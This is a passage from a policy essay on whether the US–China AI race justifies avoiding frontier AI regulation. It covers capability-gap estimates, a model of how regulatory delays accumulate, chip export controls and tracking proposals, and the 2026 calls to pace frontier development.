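R1 made it hard to maintain that China was years behind. The latest all-round estimate in months comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

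p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities from results in cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then draws one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and the American line is about eight months ahead. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro, so its odds are roughly 12 times better.

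DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Other estimates of the gap in months are close to CAISI's. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed the frontier by four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and by seven months on average. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, found a smaller gap in cybersecurity, where V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models had been six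 to ten months behind through most of 2025.

The gap may no longer be closing. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

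The race looks closer when the gap is measured in per cent rather than months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's figure of 2.7% for the gap between the two countries' top models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. But a small difference in score can represent many months of work, especially on tests where both models score near the maximum. Months are also the more useful unit for the race argument, because delays are measured in time.

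The estimate of two or three years clearly no longer holds, and it may have measured a different kind of gap from Epoch AI's figures. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, and a forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. A follower that is improving faster can be three years behind by the first measure and much less by the second.

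Anderljung's 2023 estimate for open-weight models is also outdated. He told 80,000 Hours that they were about two years behind the most capable systems and guessed that the gap might grow a little. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. Wang's word "precarious" fits the American position better now than when he used it.

To keep its lead, the United States now also has to stay ahead of many Chinese companies rather than one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies and dozens of Chinese developers that take turns near the top.

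### Which developers the rules would slow

There is little evidence on how much licensing would slow American companies. OpenAI and Google both warned the White House in 2025 that burdensome rules could harm American competitiveness. Abiri replies that good regulation often helps innovation, and cites reviews of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. But those reviews concern factories that compete over decades, so we can't infer from them how much a ten-week safety test would set back a developer with an eight-month lead.

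China has tried a form of approval before release. Under its rules of August 2023, a public service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rules were milder than the April draft. They exempted research and services not offered to the Chinese public, and called for developers to improve the accuracy of their training data without requiring them to guarantee it.

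A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, describes the assessment. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. When people check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

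Schmidt is wrong that China does not stop to regulate AI, at least for public chatbots. Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that it does, but they also thought the rules might be a "real impediment", and Chinese developers narrowed the gap while following them. This is modest evidence against the claim that requiring approval before release must cripple an industry. It is only modest because nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have moved without the rules, and tests for political content may cost less than tests for help with biological weapons.

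A shortage of computing power probably holds Chinese developers back more. According to Abiri, the United States has about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The dependence on foreign hardware that Toner, Xiao and Ding described is therefore still a serious handicap, and this supports the case for the chip controls in Anderljung and Scharre's essay. Even with this advantage in computing power, the United States leads by only about eight months.

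Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps explain this. It gives a developer some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for all the experiments behind it. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

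If Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, delaying American releases also delays them, because they can't query unreleased models. If the United States stops the distillation, its lead should grow, but China's progress will then depend less on when American companies release their models.

### How delays add up

Suppose the United States leads by L months and a rule delays each of n generations of American models by D months. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so a share k of each delay also holds them up. After n generations the lead is

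L − nD(1 − k).

This example assumes a delay of 2.5 months in each of three model generations. That is the middle of the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested developers might wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| Lead at the start | No delay passed on (k = 0) | Half passed on (k = 0.5) | All passed on (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
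| 8 months (CAISI, all-round tests) | 0.5 | 4.25 | 8 |
| 7 months (Epoch AI, average for 2023 to 2025) | −0.5 | 3.25 | 7 |
| 4 months (UK AISI's lowest figure, cybersecurity only) | −3.5 | 0.25 | 4 |

With CAISI's figure, if Chinese developers feel none of the delay, the United States keeps half a month of its lead and would lose the rest in the fourth generation. If they feel half of the delay, more than four months remain. In cybersecurity, the United States would fall behind unless Chinese developers felt at least 47% of the delay. The two sides implicitly disagree about the value of k, which nobody has measured, so the calculation can't settle the dispute.

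The formula also assumes that each delay postpones work on the next model. For example, a company might finish a model every six months, the first on 1 January, and have to test each one for 2.5 months before release. If it can start building the next model during the tests, it will release its models in mid-March, mid-September and the following mid-March. Each release will be 2.5 months late, but the delay won't grow from one model to the next.

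If the company must wait for the tests to end before starting the next model, it finishes the second model in mid-September and the third around 1 June. It releases the third in mid-August, 7.5 months late, and each further generation would add another 2.5 months to the delay.

Most of the delay under Anderljung and Scharre's licence would probably not accumulate from one model to the next, because the longest tests come between training and release. Their review before training could delay the next model, but a developer might avoid this by submitting its plans while the previous model is still in training. A wait before using a new model for research postpones later work, but by less than the full wait, because researchers can carry on with the older model. A company that can't sell its latest model also earns less money to spend on the next one.

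### What the lead is worth

A rule might be worth having even if it would shrink the American lead. Andreessen thinks the lead matters more than almost anything because a dominant China would export its system of control. That would be a serious harm, but he has to show that the months saved by avoiding a particular rule would determine whether America or China dominates.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026) that the United States can act alone, though much depends on the type of regulation. Nobody would suspend the Clean Air Act until China passed one, he points out, because American air pollution harms Americans. American law already holds AI companies liable for fraud and libel, and it would be strange to excuse them until China held AI companies liable too. He extends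 the argument to a possible AI commission that would protect property and cybersecurity. On climate change, where the harm crosses borders, he thinks acting first can still bring domestic benefits and may encourage other countries to follow.

He says his commission should protect against serious domestic risks, avoid stifling desirable innovation and not endanger American interests. The last condition leaves much of the race argument unanswered, because the argument's supporters believe that licensing would endanger those interests. He also concedes that a rule meant to prevent AI cyberattacks could backfire by slowing the development of AI defences.

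Sunstein's reasoning is strongest when the American product causes the harm. It is weaker for the threats that most concern Anderljung and Scharre, since someone who can't get help with a pathogen from an American model may get it from a Chinese open-weight model a few months later. An American licence would still delay access by those months, and the government could use the time to improve its defences.

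Abiri rejects the idea that deregulation makes a country safer, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that it holds only if the country can gain a lasting lead, regulation would cause substantial delay, and the gain in security outweighs the new dangers. He thinks the first condition already fails. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Leads are also hard to keep because models are becoming much cheaper to run, developers publish many of their methods, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. When the United States and China each drop safeguards to keep up with the other, both face more disinformation, easier access to biological weapons and, eventually, systems they can't control.

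He supports regulation for almost the opposite reason to Toner, Xiao and Ding. They thought the United States could regulate AI without falling behind because its lead was large, while he thinks a lead that disappears within months isn't worth giving up safety for. As the gap has narrowed, his argument has become stronger and theirs has become weaker.

But Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year's lead brought decisive advantages, such as a breakthrough in defence. In a comment on Sunstein's essay, Matt Reardon similarly suggests that AI may have a threshold beyond which the winner takes everything, and that the same race might end in disaster for everyone. A lead of eight months could then matter enormously, even if China would otherwise have caught up the following year. But the leader would also be building its most dangerous system at that point, and skipping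 tests to get there first would make disaster more likely.

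## How the race argument has shaped American AI policy

American technology companies used the race argument years before ChatGPT. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies used the same argument over the next eight years to resist safety rules and win military contracts.

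### Rules for developers

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. It was milder than Anderljung and Scharre's licence because developers would not have needed the state's permission. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, paid for a website where it warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom said it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. His objection is closer to the case for light-touch regulation than to the race argument, so the veto is weak evidence that the warning about China worked. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety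 plans and report serious incidents.

The Trump administration used the race argument to defend a decision it had already made. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and in January 2024 Anderljung and Korinek called for the government to go further. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". "Hamstrung" is a strong word for what *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) calls basic reporting requirements, and Sacks gave no estimate of how much time companies had spent on the reports.

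Vice President JD Vance has used the argument against pausing, because he fears that if the United States stops to work on safety, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz extended it to regulation in May 2025, when he announced a Senate hearing on AI and said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Cruz's claim needs more support than Vance's. A pause would by definition delay American companies, but many European rules concern how companies use AI and may not delay a frontier model at all. Fear of falling behind extends to Democrats. Arbel and Tokson also quote Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, who warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind "everywhere".

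The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, turned the argument into a policy programme. It opens by declaring that the United States is competing for global dominance in AI, and it calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres and quicker government purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department. It also tells officials to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks, which has no obvious connection with overtaking China. OpenAI had used the argument just as broadly in its comments on the plan. According to Transformer, those comments mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data.

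The plan discourages states from regulating AI, and Congress had already considered stopping them. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The head of one technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist said that a different system in every state would slow American companies down. Advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Concern about conflicting state laws is a reasonable argument for one national law, but the moratorium would have blocked state regulation without creating a national law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025.

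Efforts to block state laws continued in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 that would override state AI laws for a shorter period and write existing federal programmes into law. Meanwhile Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had launched Leading the Future, a campaign group that raised over $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". After the November 2026 midterm elections, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

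### Two ideas of winning

People who want the United States to win the AI race disagree about whether to sell China chips because they have different ideas of what there is to win. Many in the Biden administration believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting military and economic advantage. On that view, any delay to China's training runs is valuable, and chips are the easiest thing to withhold. Amodei set out a version of this strategy in 2024, in which allied democracies would build AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they became democratic.

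Sacks thinks of victory as market share. He says the United States wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He would rather see Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If Krishnan is right, denying China chips for a year or two achieves little, and American companies may permanently lose a customer as a result.

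Nvidia has a commercial interest in that conclusion and argued for it in a report to the government that The Wire China reviewed. Nvidia predicted that if Washington kept it out of China, chip sales by the Chinese company Huawei would soar, and Huawei could eventually supply the rest of the world. The report gave no date for this and did not discuss how much worse Huawei's chips were. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

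Both effects could be real, since a sale gives a Chinese developer computing power now and a refusal gives Huawei a customer. But if China will build its own chip-making equipment anyway, as Anderljung and Scharre expected, selling it Nvidia chips will not delay its independence much, and the computing power is a clear gain for its developers.

While SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision, Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, again argued that governments could regulate AI by controlling access to chips. *Sharper* (2026) collects work by other experts at his think tank, CNAS, who have argued for this position in the current dispute. In it, Janet Egan and James Sanders argue that selling better chips to China threatens one of American AI's main advantages. Egan and Michelle Nie also want tighter limits on chip-making equipment, because those would reduce China's production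 capacity for years.

Their colleague Daniel Remler is no less worried about China, but he wants policymakers to drop the idea of a race. He counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems and argues that the danger depends on what those systems can do, regardless of how far ahead American systems are. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), an essay that CNAS republished from Just Security, rejects the sprint for a different reason. It argues that the country that gains most will be the one that gets AI into its schools, factories and armed forces, even if it doesn't have the best model.

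Someone's support for chip controls is a poor guide to their view of domestic regulation. At a Senate hearing in December 2026 (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that losing the AI race was "not an option" as he demanded stricter control of an American company. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wanted both stricter control and limits on AI development at home, the combination that Anderljung and Scharre had proposed.

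### Chip controls since 2023

Since the essay came out, the US has tightened some controls on chips and loosened others. In November 2023 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to an office outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* records that the department reminded exporters of this requirement in May 2026. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and also put controls on the weights of some models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

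Trump then let Nvidia sell China the H200, a 2023 chip that Biden's controls had blocked. He announced the decision in December 2025, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put it into effect the following month. Under the new policy, officials consider each application individually instead of presuming they will refuse it. The government takes a quarter of the proceeds. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the other conditions, including proof that American buyers have enough chips, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards against unapproved remote users.

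Remote use had become the main gap in the controls. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent time on one in another country. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop it. Unusually, the announcement by the department's export bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026).

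Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, and

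12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading its Chinese customers over several buildings. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

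None of this stops outright smuggling. At the December hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), he explained that the chips go astray after Nvidia sells them to computer manufacturers, and that Nvidia often doesn't know the final user. He said the company had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The Senate committee is continuing its inquiry and has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

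A registry of chip owners would help with the problem Huang described, but the United States still doesn't have one. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) complains that "we have no idea where" the chips go. A registry might not be very hard to set up, at least for new chips. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* notes that fewer than two dozen facilities in the world can make advanced AI chips, so a registry could begin with their existing records.

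The nearest thing to a registry is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make exporters of advanced chips use some method of detecting diversion. The Commerce Department could choose inspections, declarations by companies or electronic location checks. In one kind of location check, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

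d = 200t / 2 kilometres

away. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. The method does depend on the chip's identity being hard to copy, because otherwise some other device could answer from the approved address. It also can't show who is renting the chip.

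The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that such requirements were "potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives had apparently been more positive. In an interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Huang has since told senators that Nvidia has a location tool called Fleet Intelligence, but that some customers and countries may not accept it.

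The bill's inspections are weaker than the random, short-notice checks that CNAS designed in 2023. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, noticed in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text asks for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips for the day. The department would also have a year after the bill became law to impose any requirement.

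The Chip Security Act may pass soon. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that Senate leaders planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act, which concerns chip-making equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, the day of the Nvidia hearing. The Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress has not yet voted on the final package.

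### The calls to slow down in 2026

Until 2026 the companies building frontier models mostly cited China as a reason to go faster. On 28 July more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him. Trump replied that slowing down would help China.

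In November, Amodei followed with a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan resembles the 2023 licence but intervenes at a different point.

| | Licence proposed by Anderljung and Scharre | Amodei's plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | By the developer, before training and again before release | Mandatory for frontier developers |
| Outside scrutiny | The regulator and outside teams examine the trained model | Outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies |
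| What the government can stop | Release; the essay doesn't say whether it can forbid training | Risky training |
| Waiting time | As long as the tests take | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one |

Most of Anderljung and Scharre's safeguards apply just before release, and none covers a company's use of its own model. By 2026 AI was writing most of the leading companies' code, and a model could do its most consequential work, helping to build its successor, before its release. Amodei's waiting period and resident evaluators address this internal use.

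Amodei opposes a general pause. He has long asked for tighter export controls and has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. He shares this fear with supporters of the race argument but rejects their conclusion that regulation helps China.

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". The support of Altman, Musk and Hassabis in September doesn't rebut that charge, since they too run companies rich enough to pay for the tests. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would most restrict whichever company had the strongest model and give its competitors time to catch up. That makes it Amodei's best defense against the charge, but since some of those competitors are Chinese, it is also the provision most open to Trump's objection.

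### Whose interest the argument serves

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that it was just a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, while his company, Scale AI, was selling its services to the Pentagon, including a $249 million deal in 2022. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

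Officials have had business ties too. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology officials, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Those ties justify suspicion but don't prove insincerity, because people who believe that AI will decide the contest with China have good reason to work for AI companies or invest in them. The critics also have connections to the dispute. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, which helped shape the Biden administration's approach to chips.

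Lobbying also fails to explain much of what the Biden administration did. Axios reporters found in January 2025 that every background conversation with its senior officials came back to China. Those officials restricted chip exports at the expense of some of the country's most valuable companies, which would be strange if they saw the threat from China as just a slogan. Nvidia cited competition with China as a reason to sell more there.

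Arbel and Tokson focus less on motives than on the argument's effects once people accept it. They argue that talk of a race lets regulators skip weighing a rule's costs against its benefits, as they usually do for medicines or cars. It also gives companies that neglect safety "a convenient alibi". And it can help bring about the race it describes, because each country takes the other's spending as proof of hostile intent. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.
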